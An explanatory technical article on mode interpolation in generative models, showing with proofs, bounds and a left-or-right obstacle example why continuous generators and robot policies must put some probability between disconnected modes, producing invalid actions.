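# Why generative models produce samples between disconnected modes, and how such samples become invalid robot actions

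## What does it mean for a model to generate something between modes?

A generative model is a neural network trained on a collection of examples, such as images, molecules or robot movements, to produce new ones. In many collections, the examples fall into separate clusters, called modes, with nothing valid between them. A model may still produce an output between two modes. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as an explanation for the extra and missing fingers in generated pictures of hands. For a robot, such an output can be a movement that drives it into an obstacle.

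A robot has an obstacle directly in its way. It can pass on the left or the right, but it will collide if it goes straight. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot must go round a kitchen island to reach a microwave. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a robot that can go round either side of a T-shaped block before pushing it. In our example, we can represent each route by a single number, the robot's sideways offset in metres as it passes the centre of the obstacle, with left negative. Half of the human demonstrators pass at about −1 and half at about +1. Any offset between −0.5 and +0.5 ends in a collision.

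### Density, support and gap

Generating an object means drawing a random sample from a probability distribution, as Holderrieth and Erives explain in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026). A probability density p assigns each possible object a number, zero or greater, that is larger where samples are more likely to fall nearby. For a single quantity such as the offset, the probability of landing between two values is the area under the curve of p between them. Suppose the demonstrators' offsets follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution around each of −1 and +1 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Then p is about 2 per metre at −1 and +1 and about 8 × 10⁻²² per metre at zero, and roughly one demonstration in 3.5 million would hit the obstacle.

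The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives probability, and it is disconnected when it falls into separate pieces. Here, a mode is one of those pieces. (In everyday statistics, a mode is a peak of the density, and two peaks can be so close that the outcomes between them are also common.) The gap is the region between two modes, where the true distribution has little or no probability. A Gaussian density never reaches zero, so the support in the example is technically the whole line, but in practice a density of 10⁻²¹ is negligible.

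A robot acts on what its cameras show, so the relevant distribution is that of the actions given a single observation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines modes for each observation s. The demonstrated actions for s lie in a finite number of sets, which are the modes, and the smallest distance between any two of these sets, Δ(s), is greater than zero. Conditioning on s can change the number of modes. If the demonstrators always went left round red obstacles and right round blue ones, the data as a whole would contain both routes, but each observation would have only one mode and therefore no gap between modes.

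### The average of two right answers

Robots often learn such skills through behavioural cloning, which *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes as supervised learning from observations to actions. The network, or policy, receives what the demonstrator saw and is trained to predict what the demonstrator did. For continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, the simplest method is to minimise the mean squared error. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that move among pedestrians, uses this loss, which is the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the demonstrations, where a is the demonstrator's action in situation s and π(s) is the policy's prediction.

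In the left-or-right problem, minimizing squared error steers the robot into the obstacle. If the demonstrations are exactly −1 and +1, in equal numbers, a policy that always outputs +1 has a squared error of 0 on half of them and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. A policy that always outputs 0, the straight path, has an error of 1 on every demonstration. That is half the average error of either correct answer, and more data of the same kind will not change this.

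*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) proves the general result. Adding and subtracting the average action for the given observation inside the square splits the expected error into two terms. One is the squared distance between the network's output and that average, and the other is the variance of the data around the average, which the network cannot influence. The error is therefore smallest when the output equals the average, but Bishop pointed out that the average of several correct values need not be correct. One of the paper's two demonstration problems is robot inverse kinematics, the task of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point, which can have several quite different solutions.

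Whether the average action causes a collision depends on the scene. If more than three quarters of the demonstrators had gone left, the mean offset would lie beyond −0.5 and the robot would narrowly avoid a collision. Datres and colleagues consider such successes lucky. In their test, a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, and a deterministic regression policy averaged them and never succeeded.

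Current policies usually predict the next k actions from one observation, and the robot executes them as a unit. Zhao and colleagues called this action chunking, a term they borrowed from psychology. Chunking leaves fewer decision points at which small errors can build up. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes as puzzling that policies often fail completely without it. With chunking, a mode consists of action sequences rather than single actions. A chunk of 60 two-dimensional actions, the size Datres and colleagues used in simulation, is a single point in a 120-dimensional space. The routes to the left and right of an obstacle are two such points, and the point halfway between them is a route straight through the obstacle.

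### From noise to a sample

A network can avoid averaging if it represents the whole distribution of actions instead of one value. Most current generators of images and actions do this by computing each sample from a latent, a vector z of random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Different latents give different samples, so the same observation can lead to a left turn on one run and a right turn on the next. The latents form one connected cloud, densest at the centre and with no holes. The generator map is the function from latent to finished sample. In a robot policy, the action head computes this map, taking the encoded observation and a latent as input and returning an action or an action chunk.

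*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of generators that compute the map in a single pass. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator G turns noise z into a sample G(z) and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder maps each training example to a distribution over nearby latents, and a decoder reconstructs the example from a latent drawn from that distribution. To generate a new sample, one draws a latent from the Gaussian and runs only the decoder.

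A VAE has the same averaging problem on a smaller scale. Its decoder typically minimises a squared error, so where the latent distributions of two examples overlap, the best output is a weighted average of both. Lai and colleagues call this a fundamental reason for the blur in VAE images. The policy of Zhao and colleagues is a VAE conditioned on camera images and joint positions, but they set the latent to zero at run time, so the policy returns one fixed chunk of actions for each observation and cannot choose between modes at random.

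Flow matching and diffusion models take many small steps instead. In a flow model the latent is the starting position X₀ of a moving point, and a network supplies the point's velocity:

dXₜ/dt = uₜ(Xₜ), from t = 0 to t = 1.

uₜ(x) is the direction and speed at which a point at x should move at time t. The sampler takes a small step in that direction, evaluates the network again at the new position and repeats. The position at t = 1 is the sample. A half-noisy point x could have come from many different data points, and a different velocity would lead to each one. Holderrieth and Erives show that the ideal uₜ(x) is the average of these velocities, each weighted by how probable it is that x came from that data point.

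The left-or-right problem shows the effect of the weights when the demonstrations are at exactly −1 and +1 and the schedule is the common one that mixes data and noise in the proportions t and 1 − t. At t = 0.5, a point 10 centimetres to the right of the centre could still belong to either side, and its velocity is only about 0.2 to the right. At t = 0.9, the same point almost certainly belongs to the right side, and its velocity is about 9 to the right. At the mirror-image point, 20 centimetres away, the velocity is about 9 to the left.

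A diffusion model learns the score, which is

∇ₓ log pₜ(x),

where pₜ is the density of the data after the addition of the amount of noise that belongs to step t. The score is an arrow at every point x, and it points in the direction in which the log density rises most steeply. Moving along it takes a noisy sample towards more likely territory. Many diffusion samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. Soh and Lim treat all these random draws together as one longer latent, so that the sampler remains a single map from noise to sample. With Gaussian noise a simple formula converts the score into the velocity and back, and the two kinds of model differ less than their names suggest. Chi and colleagues generate action chunks by diffusion, and on their physical robots ten denoising steps took about a tenth of a second.

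### Collapse and leakage

A generator that avoids averaging can still fail to produce some of the modes in the data, which is called mode collapse. For example, a robot might always pass on the left, although half of the demonstrators went right. Its actions become less varied, but not necessarily less safe. In Datres and colleagues' tissue-grasping test, a policy that had collapsed to one of the two grasps still succeeded in 85% of trials. The missing mode becomes a problem when something blocks the remaining one.

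With leakage, both modes are present. The robot usually passes on the left or right but occasionally heads for the middle. A toy generator shows why. Let the latent be a single Gaussian number z and let the offset be tanh(5z), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Most negative latents give a pass on the left and most positive ones a pass on the right. But the curve has to cross zero, and every latent between about −0.11 and +0.11 gives an offset that hits the obstacle. This strip of latents is called the seam, and samples from it are called bridge samples. The leakage is the share of draws that land in the seam, here about 9%. A steeper curve, tanh(50z), narrows the seam and cuts the leakage to 0.9%. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input, which is 5 for the first curve and 50 for the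 second. Soh and Lim prove that a continuous map that reaches both sides always has such a seam.

Maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to make the data as probable as possible, penalises leakage into the gap between modes far less than collapse. Lai and colleagues explain that the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where the data have some. By contrast, a model that puts 1% of its samples in the gap but otherwise matches the data perfectly loses only about 0.01 in average log-likelihood. This argument is exact only for models that maximise the likelihood itself. VAEs and diffusion models optimise a bound on it, and GANs do not use it.

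The success rate alone is not enough to identify which failure has occurred, so it helps to also count the modes a policy covers. Datres and colleagues measured both on two simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes each. Their generative policies covered nearly all of the routes but succeeded in only 37 to 52% of runs, which rules out mode collapse as the main cause of failure. For the flow-matching policy, they link the low success rate to broad regions of latents that decode to invalid routes.

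### When a sample counts as a hallucination

Aithal and colleagues call a sample from the gap a hallucination, and define it by its density. With q as the true density and ε as a small threshold, the set of hallucinated outputs is

H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε},

and everything outside this set forms the ε-support. They take ε to be zero or, for distributions that never quite reach zero, vanishingly small. (With ε at zero the condition has to mean q(x) = 0, since no density is negative.) Mode interpolation is one particular way into this set. The model generates θx + (1 − θ)y, a weighted mix of two points x and y from the ε-support, and the mix falls below the threshold. With x = −1, y = +1 and θ = ½, the result is the straight path into the obstacle.

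This definition compares a sample with the distribution, not with the training set. An offset of 1.03 metres that no demonstrator happened to drive is new but not a hallucination. We can apply the test directly only where q is known, as it is for synthetic data. A low-density action also isn't necessarily dangerous. A robot that swings out three metres to the left does something that practically no demonstrator would do, but it may hit nothing. For this reason, Soh and Lim define an action hallucination by whether the action breaks a physical or environmental constraint.

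For language models, "hallucination" usually means fluent text that fails an outside check, such as factual accuracy. A popular misconception would pass the density test because it is common in training text, while a true but very odd sentence might fail. Aithal and colleagues describe a model that draws two triangles in one picture although its training images never contain more than one. The picture makes no claim that could be false, so it is a hallucination only because the source of the data never produces such pictures. Language models also choose their output from a list of discrete symbols, which has no entry halfway between "left" and "right".

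## Why must a continuous generator that covers two separate modes also produce points between them?

A continuous curve from −1 to +1 must cross zero, so the toy generator tanh(5z) maps some latents into the obstacle. In a real robot policy, the modes may be sets of points in a 120-dimensional space, where there is no single zero to cross. The argument still works because it relies only on the fact that a continuous function maps an unbroken path to an unbroken path. Soh and Lim use this fact to prove that a policy that can go both left and right has a positive probability of producing a forbidden action. They call this result the topological barrier.

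### The path from left to right

Fix one situation s and write π(s, z) for the action that the policy computes from the latent z. Soh and Lim make the following assumptions:

- The latent space is path-connected, so a continuous path inside it joins any two latents. It is also open, so every latent has a small ball of other latents around it.
- The density of the latents stays above some positive number on every closed and bounded part of that space.
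- For fixed s, the action π(s, z) is continuous in z.
- The safe actions in situation s include at least two separate pieces, U_L and U_R, and no continuous path of safe actions joins them.
- The forbidden actions form an open set, so a small enough change to a forbidden action always gives another forbidden action.
- At least one latent, z_L, gives an action in U_L, and at least one, z_R, gives an action in U_R.

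A Gaussian latent meets the first two conditions, and a straight line can then serve as the path from z_L to z_R:

γ(t) = (1 − t) z_L + t z_R, from t = 0 to t = 1.

The action at each point of this line is g(t) = π(s, γ(t)). Because the policy is continuous in z, these actions form an unbroken path that starts in U_L and ends in U_R. If all of them were safe, they would form a path of safe actions between the two pieces, and by assumption no such path exists. So the action is forbidden at some t\*, and the latent there, z\* = γ(t\*), belongs to the seam.

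A single bad latent would do no harm, since a draw from a continuous distribution hits any given point with probability zero. The proof therefore also has to show that the seam has some thickness. The action at z\* is forbidden and the forbidden set is open, so all actions close enough to it are forbidden too. By continuity, all latents close enough to z\* produce such actions. The seam thus contains a whole ball K of latents around z\*, and the probability of drawing a latent from K is at least

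ρ_min(K) × Vol(K) > 0,

where ρ_min(K) is a positive lower bound on the density in the ball and Vol(K) is the ball's volume.

For the generator tanh(5z), we can take z_L = −1 and z_R = +1. The line between them passes through z\* = 0, where the robot drives straight at the obstacle. Every latent between −0.1 and +0.1 gives an offset of less than half a metre, so the robot hits the obstacle. The Gaussian density on this interval is at least 0.397 and the interval is 0.2 long, so at least 7.9% of draws end in a collision. The exact figure is 8.7%, because some latents just outside the interval also cause collisions.

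The openness assumption matters because it excludes obstacles without thickness. If the obstacle were an infinitely thin post and the robot a point, only the latent z = 0 would cause a collision, which is drawn with probability zero.

In more than one dimension, points "between" the modes need not lie on a straight line from one to the other, because the path g(t) can bend. The proof establishes only that the path enters the forbidden region somewhere, since a path that avoided it would make the two modes one connected piece.

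The proof does not depend on the training method, the size of the network or the amount of data. More data may help a policy learn a thinner seam, but does not remove it. Soh and Lim also assume that the policy knows the robot's true state, so the forbidden actions do not come from poor perception.

### From GANs to invertible flows

Before this argument was used in robotics, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) made it about images in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*. If a picture of a bird cannot turn continuously into a picture of a cat without at some point showing neither, then a GAN with one continuous generator and a connected latent space cannot match the distribution of such pictures. Their smallest example has data at only two points, −2 and +2, and a latent drawn uniformly between −1 and +1. The ideal generator is a step function that jumps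 from one point to the other, but a continuous generator must also produce the values in between. The universal approximation theorem does not apply to this step function because it covers only continuous functions.

A generator can reduce this leakage by shrinking the bridge between the modes or by dropping some of the modes. Khayatkhoei and colleagues see this trade-off as a cause of missing modes in GANs. They trained a GAN on data that lay on separate line segments in a plane, and it learned one connected shape that covered the segments. The shape avoided the centre of the plane, which kept the area outside the data small. Five training runs gave consistent results. By the same reasoning, such a GAN cannot memorise its training set exactly, because N different images are N separate pieces.

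Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, turned the observation into a bound on precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the support of the true distribution. They considered two equally likely modes at a distance D from each other, a Gaussian latent, and a generator with Lipschitz constant at most L that samples both modes equally often. Its precision α then satisfies

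α + D / (L√(2π)) × exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. The second term is positive for any finite L, so the precision can never reach 1. In our example, the gap is one metre wide and L is 5, and the bound limits the precision to about 92.1%. The generator tanh(5z) achieves 91.3%, so no other generator that is equally smooth could do much better.

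The proof groups latents by the mode they map to. If two modes are a distance D apart, a generator with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least D/L in latent space to move from one to the other, so a strip at least that wide separates the two groups. Tanielian and colleagues call this strip the "no GAN's land". In their two-dimensional example, it is a narrow band across the latent space where the generator's output changes fastest. More modes require more of these strips, and for a fixed L, the upper bound on precision falls towards zero as the number of equally likely modes grows, provided the generator still covers them.

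Invertible generators are restricted further. A normalising flow is a network that turns noise into a sample and can also run backwards, from any sample to its latent, which allows the density of each sample to be calculated exactly. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) explains that, because the map and its inverse are both continuous, the support of the generated distribution must have the same topology as the support of the latent, including the same number of pieces, the same number of holes and even the same knotting. The support of a Gaussian latent is the whole space, which is in one piece and has no holes, so the support of the generated distribution must also be in one piece and have no holes.

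The two restrictions differ for data on a ring. A ring is connected, so the path argument does not rule it out, and an ordinary continuous generator can wrap a line of latents around it. An invertible flow cannot match the ring exactly, because the ring has a hole and the Gaussian does not.

An approximate match is still possible, but Cornish and colleagues prove that it comes at a price. They use the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest number M for which

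‖z − z′‖ / M ≤ ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ M ‖z − z′‖

for all pairs of latents z and z′, where f is the generator map. M is large if f stretches some distances a lot or squeezes others a lot. If the topologies differ, M must grow without limit as the generated distribution approaches the data, and this holds for all the standard training objectives. Residual flows, which cap the steepness of every layer to keep it invertible, show the effect clearly. On two-dimensional data, a flow with 10 layers visibly leaked outside the support. A flow with 100 layers did better, at a greater computational cost.

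Flow matching has the same problem because following a smooth velocity field also gives an invertible map. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) describes the result as either artificial "bridges" of probability or very stiff velocity fields, which change abruptly over a short distance. In scientific problems, a bridge can correspond to a physically implausible state.

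### Supports that are only nearly separate

Comparing supports is not enough for the Gaussian demonstrations. Their support is the whole line, like the latent's, so a continuous generator could in principle reproduce their distribution exactly. Cornish and colleagues close most of this gap with a corollary showing that M must still be large if the data are close to a distribution with separate pieces and the model is close to the data.

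Soh and Lim's version does not have this loophole, because the obstacle, not the data, defines the forbidden region. Even a perfect copy of the Gaussian demonstrators would very occasionally hit the obstacle, as the demonstrators would.

It is less clear whether images form separate modes. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) call this an open problem in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*. They suggest that GANs and VAEs may do well on photographs of faces because these do not form well-separated modes. The theorem assumes a gap between modes, so we have to establish separately that one exists.

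### A positive probability can be tiny

The path argument proves only that the probability of producing points between the modes is greater than zero. A generator as steep as tanh(5,000,000z) also satisfies the theorem but would hit the obstacle only about once in 11 million draws. The minimum probability depends on the steepness of the generator and the width of the gap.

A sampler with many steps can be very steep even if its network is not, because the stretching factors of the steps multiply. Ten steps that each double the distance between two nearby points increase it about a thousandfold. Salmona and colleagues say this is probably why their diffusion models put little probability between modes even though the score network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant.

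### Does fresh noise help?

With fresh noise at every step, the same starting point can lead to the left on one run and to the right on the next. This may look like a way out, but it isn't. In the sampler that Salmona and colleagues analyse, each step has the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (αₖ/2) s(xₖ, σₖ) + √αₖ zₖ₊₁,

where s is the learned score at noise level σₖ, αₖ sets the size of the step and zₖ₊₁ is a fresh Gaussian vector. The starting point x₀ is also Gaussian noise. After N steps in d dimensions, the sample is a function of N + 1 Gaussian vectors, which together make up one Gaussian latent with d(N + 1) dimensions. For a 120-dimensional action chunk and ten steps, this latent has 1,320 dimensions.

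The larger latent space is still connected, and the map is continuous if the score network is. We can therefore gradually blend all the noise from a run that ended on the left into all the noise from a run that ended on the right. The final action moves continuously from one side to the other, so some blend along the way produces an action that makes the robot hit the obstacle.

A generator can avoid producing points between the modes if it also takes in noise whose distribution depends on the latent in the right way. Cornish and colleagues add a second random variable u to a normalising flow and draw it from a distribution that depends on the latent z. They prove that, under mild conditions, some choice of this distribution makes the generated support match the true one exactly. A latent that would otherwise map into the gap can then map to either mode, depending on u.

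To do this, however, u must fall randomly into one of two separate groups of values for some latents, with nothing in between. The version Cornish and colleagues trained draws u from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are computed from z by networks. If those networks are continuous, u is a continuous function of z and extra Gaussian noise, so the path argument applies again. The trained version can reduce the leakage, and it outperformed ordinary flows in their tests, but it cannot eliminate leakage into a gap if it covers both sides. Cornish and colleagues caution that it may not be flexible enough to achieve the exact match.

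### Breaking the path

Khayatkhoei and colleagues identified two ways to produce separate pieces, using either a disconnected latent space or a discontinuous generator. In our example, the policy could toss a coin to choose −1 or +1 and then add a little Gaussian noise to the chosen offset. The latent then consists of the coin toss and the noise, and no continuous path leads from heads to tails. The argument would also not apply to a policy that switches from one network to another when z crosses zero, because its output can jump there.

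The discrete choice removes the bridge between modes, but it may not prevent every collision. Guilhoto and colleagues recommend mixture density networks, which output the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians. The model samples by choosing one Gaussian at random and then drawing from it. The tails of each Gaussian still extend into the gap, although the probability there is very small if the Gaussians are narrow. The model also needs enough choices, because, as Khayatkhoei and colleagues point out, if there are fewer generators than modes, at least one generator has to cover several modes and will again produce points between them.

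The exact flow towards two isolated points has a jump in the limit, but a sampler that evaluates a continuous network a finite number of times cannot produce one.

### One observation at a time

In a robot policy, all of this applies to each observation separately. Datres and colleagues count a mode as represented only if the policy gives it a probability above a chosen threshold τ for that observation. They conclude that a policy that represents many modes must have sharp transitions in latent space or bridge regions in action space. Soh and Lim's proof requires only a single latent on each side, rather than a minimum probability.

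When the obstacle's colour decides the side, red for left and blue for right, a policy need not produce actions between the two for either colour. But if it is continuous in its observations, it could still fail on some shade of purple, because its action must pass through intermediate values as the colour changes from red to blue. This is the same path argument with observations in place of latents, and it matters only if the robot encounters a purple obstacle.

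Whether the theorem applies also depends on what counts as an action. A robot two metres from the obstacle can safely roll a few centimetres to the left, to the right or straight ahead, so its safe actions form one piece and the theorem does not apply. But Soh and Lim note that the actions that still let the robot reach its goal in time may form separate pieces. A small step straight ahead would then be safe but leave the robot unable to reach its goal in time. Longer action chunks cover more of the route, so the valid choices are more likely to be separate.

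## How much probability must fall in the gap?

The minimum leakage depends on the steepness of the generator, the width of the gap, and the share of samples that go to each mode. These quantities are linked because any border that divides Gaussian latents into two large groups has many latents close to it.

### The shortest border through a Gaussian cloud

Among all shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the equivalent for Gaussian noise, where places near the centre count for more than places far out. Take any set A of latents with probability a, and add all the latents within a distance r of it. The enlarged set Aᵣ then satisfies

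P(Aᵣ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. The result dates from the 1970s and is due to Borell and to Sudakov and Tsirelson.

The two sides of the inequality are equal if A is a half-space, meaning all the latents on one side of a flat cut. For example, consider two-dimensional latents, with half of them in A and r = 0.1. If A is everything to the left of a line through the centre, the enlargement adds Φ(0.1) − 0.5, or about 4.0% of all latents. If A is a disc around the centre, its radius is about 1.18 and the enlargement adds about 5.8%. No shape containing half the latents adds less than the half-plane. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the minimum is the same for 1,320-dimensional latents as for one-dimensional ones.

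For small r, the minimum addition is about r × φ(Φ⁻¹(a)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The factor φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) is the length of the shortest border around a set of probability a. It is 0.40 for a set that contains half of the latents and 0.027 for one that contains 1%.

### From latents to samples

Salmona and colleagues carried the inequality over to generated samples. Let A now be a set of outputs and P(A) the probability that a sample falls in it. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, then moving a latent by at most r/L moves its output by at most r. All latents within r/L of those that map into A therefore produce outputs within r of A, and so

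P(Aᵣ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + r/L).

In our example, the obstacle covers the offsets between −0.5 and +0.5 metres. A is the set of offsets up to −0.5, and r is 1 metre, the full width of the obstacle. If L is 5 and the robot passes on the left in 46% of runs, the probability of an offset up to +0.5 is at least Φ(−0.1 + 0.2), or 54%. The robot therefore collides with the obstacle in at least 8% of runs and passes on the right in at most 46%.

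A simple generator achieves exactly this minimum. Its offset is 5z, clipped to stay between −1 and +1. It hits the obstacle when z is between −0.1 and +0.1, which happens in 8.0% of draws. The curve tanh(5z) is equally steep at the centre but starts to flatten before it clears the obstacle, so 8.7% of its draws hit the obstacle.

More generally, let W be half the width of the gap, and let the two modes lie at or beyond −W and +W. A ramp of slope L then leaks

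2Φ(W/L) − 1,

which is about 0.8 × W/L when the ratio is small. Only the ratio matters. Measuring offsets in centimetres multiplies both W and L by 100 and leaves the leakage unchanged.

Halving the leakage requires a generator that is twice as steep. A leakage of 1% requires L to be about 80W, and one in a million requires about 800,000W. For the obstacle, W is 0.5 metres, so these slopes are 40 and 400,000 metres per unit of latent. At the steeper slope, two latents that differ by 0.0000025 can send the robot past opposite sides of the obstacle.

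### The bound for robot actions

Soh and Lim extended the argument to any number M of safe modes. They assume that the modes are at least 2W apart and that every action outside a mode but less than W away from it is forbidden. They also assume that the policy has Lipschitz constant L for all latents within a distance R of the centre. The probability H of a forbidden action is then at least

Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q(R).

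Here pᵢ is the probability of drawing a latent that lies within R of the centre and maps to mode i, and q(R) is the probability of drawing one farther out.

The proof uses the group of latents that maps to each mode. Two such groups must be at least 2W/L apart, as in the proof of Tanielian and colleagues, so halos of thickness W/L around the groups do not overlap. A latent in a halo gives an action that is outside a mode but less than W from it, so the action is forbidden. The isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum probability of each halo, and the sum adds these minimums. The last term removes the parts of the halos beyond R, where the policy might be steeper than L.

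If L holds for all latents, R can be infinite and the last term disappears. For the ramp, both pᵢ are then Φ(−W/L), and the sum is exactly 2Φ(W/L) − 1. No policy that has the same L and uses both sides equally can put less probability in the gap.

A policy that drops one of the modes need not leak at all, but it still gets the distribution wrong. Salmona and colleagues therefore also bounded the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data fall equally into two pieces with a gap of width 2W, this distance is at least

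Φ(W/L) − ½.

With L at 5 and W at 0.5, the minimum is 4.0%, half the ramp's actual leakage. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight, mainly because it does not account for every sample in the gap also being missing from a mode. But it holds for every generator with that L, including those that drop a mode. As the gap widens, the minimum rises towards ½, which is the distance for a generator that produces one of two equal modes perfectly and never produces the other. If the data are split 90 to 10, the 4.0% falls to about 1.6%, because dropping a rare mode is a smaller error.

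### An exact copy is far steeper than a safe one

A continuous generator could in principle match the Gaussian demonstrations exactly, and Salmona and colleagues calculated how steep it would have to be. When r is very small, their inequality becomes a lower bound on the density. If half of the samples lie on each side of a point on a line, the density at that point is at least φ(0)/L, or about 0.4/L. A generator therefore needs a very large L to match a distribution with a very low density at the midpoint.

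For two equally likely Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart, this gives

L ≥ σ exp(D² / (8σ²)).

With D = 1 and σ = 0.05, the exponent is 50 and L must be at least 2.6 × 10²⁰. The demonstrators' distribution in our example is the same one scaled up by a factor of 2, so an exact copy needs an L of about 5.2 × 10²⁰. If one of the two Gaussians contains 1% of the data, the required L falls by only a factor of 15.

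In one dimension, the least steep map that reproduces the data distribution exactly sends each percentile of the latent to the same percentile of the data. For two equal Gaussians, its steepness equals the minimum above. Salmona and colleagues knew of no proof that the corresponding map is also the least steep in higher dimensions.

A generator can be safe without being this steep. The demonstrators hit the obstacle in about one in 3.5 million runs, and a ramp with an L of about 1.4 million hits it equally rarely. The exact copy is steeper because it must also reproduce the density at the centre of the gap, which is many orders of magnitude lower than near the edges. The shape of the density inside the obstacle doesn't matter for a robot as long as the total probability of hitting it is the same.

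### Many modes

If there are M equally likely modes and W/L is small, every pᵢ is close to 1/M and the bound of Soh and Lim is approximately

H ≥ (W/L) × M φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M)).

The factor that multiplies W/L is 0.80 for two modes, 1.97 for 16 and 2.67 for 100. It grows only about as fast as the square root of log M. Adding modes creates more groups of latents, but each group is smaller and has a shorter border.

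Tanielian and colleagues' limit on precision falls towards zero extremely slowly as the number of modes grows. If W/L is 0.01, the limit given by their formula for large M does not fall below 50% until there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ modes.

Modes in a row leak much more than this minimum. Suppose the modes are parallel strips and every gap runs across the whole space, so that a path from the first strip to the third must go through the second or around it through a similar amount of forbidden output. The inequality of Salmona and colleagues then applies to each gap separately. If k of the M modes lie below a gap, the gap must contain at least about 2(W/L) φ(Φ⁻¹(k/M)) of the probability. The sum over all the gaps is about 0.56 × M × W/L, which grows in proportion to M. Soh and Lim simulated such strips and also found that leakage rose roughly linearly with the number of modes.

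The table compares the leakage for small W/L, in multiples of W/L. The middle column is for modes that are all equally far apart, with the best arrangement of latents.

| Equally likely modes | General lower bound | Equidistant modes, best arrangement | Modes in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 2.50 | 8.97 |
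| 100 | 2.67 | 3.55 | 56.4 |

When W/L is 0.01, a generator with 16 equidistant modes could put as little as 2.5% of its probability in the gaps between them, while one with 16 modes in a row would put at least about 9% there.

### How to divide the latents

The general lower bound cannot be attained for three or more equal modes. Attaining it would require each group of latents to be a half-space, and three half-spaces that each hold a third of the probability cannot partition the space. When Tanielian and colleagues published their bound for many modes, they expected it to be loose because they knew of no result on the best division into three or more groups.

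Milman and Neeman proved such a result in 2022, and *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) applied it to generators. The best division is a simplicial cluster, which assigns each latent to the nearest of M points that are equally far from each other and all the same distance from the centre. Two points give the flat cut through the centre, and three give three 120-degree wedges. The latent space must have at least M − 1 dimensions, so a 120-dimensional space can be divided this way for up to 121 modes.

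In a simplicial cluster, every group borders every other group, and each border is only part of a flat cut. For three modes in a plane, the borders are three half-lines from the centre. When the modes lie in a row, the latents for the first and third modes cannot share a short border, because the outputs between them include the second mode and two gaps. The borders are then parallel cuts, and those near the centre run all the way across the noise, through its densest part.

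Issenhuth and colleagues prove that, for a large enough L, a generator that uses a simplicial cluster gets arbitrarily close to the best possible precision. They assume that the modes are equally likely, that each lies in its own ball, and that the midpoint between any two modes is closer to those two than to any third. They argue that this last condition, which modes in a row violate, is reasonable for images because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar. It may not hold for robot actions, because five grasp positions along the handle of a tool, for example, are much more like a row.

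They could not show that the simplicial arrangement is the only optimal one. If the modes are unequal, the optimal shape stays the same, but the guarantee on precision no longer holds. If the number of modes exceeds the latent dimension plus one, the best division is unknown.

Trained GANs come close to these shapes, though they aren't explicitly trained to. Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN with a three-dimensional latent on three classes of handwritten digits, and its latents separated into three wedges, like a propeller. For three almost equidistant points in a plane, the borders again met in the middle, but for three almost aligned points they became two parallel lines.

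They also trained generators of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the class of a picture from its latent. The classifier's accuracy correlated with the generator's precision at 0.98. The correlation alone does not show that the better arrangement caused the higher precision, since wider networks can also be steeper.

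### A cap on the number of modes

Datres and colleagues turned the question round and asked how many modes a policy of a given steepness can cover. With τ again as the probability above which a mode counts as covered and Δ as the smallest distance between two modes, the number N of covered modes satisfies

N ≤ 1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ) × L/Δ ⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The proof uses the same halos, now with a thickness of Δ/(2L). Each covered mode needs its own group of latents and its own halo, and the total probability cannot exceed 1.

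The cap increases linearly with L/Δ, but it is often too high to be useful. For τ = 1%, it is 1 + 545 × L/Δ. Fewer than 100 modes can each have more than 1% of the probability anyway, so the cap only matters if L/Δ is below about 0.18. The policies that Datres and colleagues trained had measured L/Δ values of about 1.7 to 18, all above that threshold.

An earlier step of their proof gives a much stronger limit:

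N ≤ 1 / Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + Δ/(2L)).

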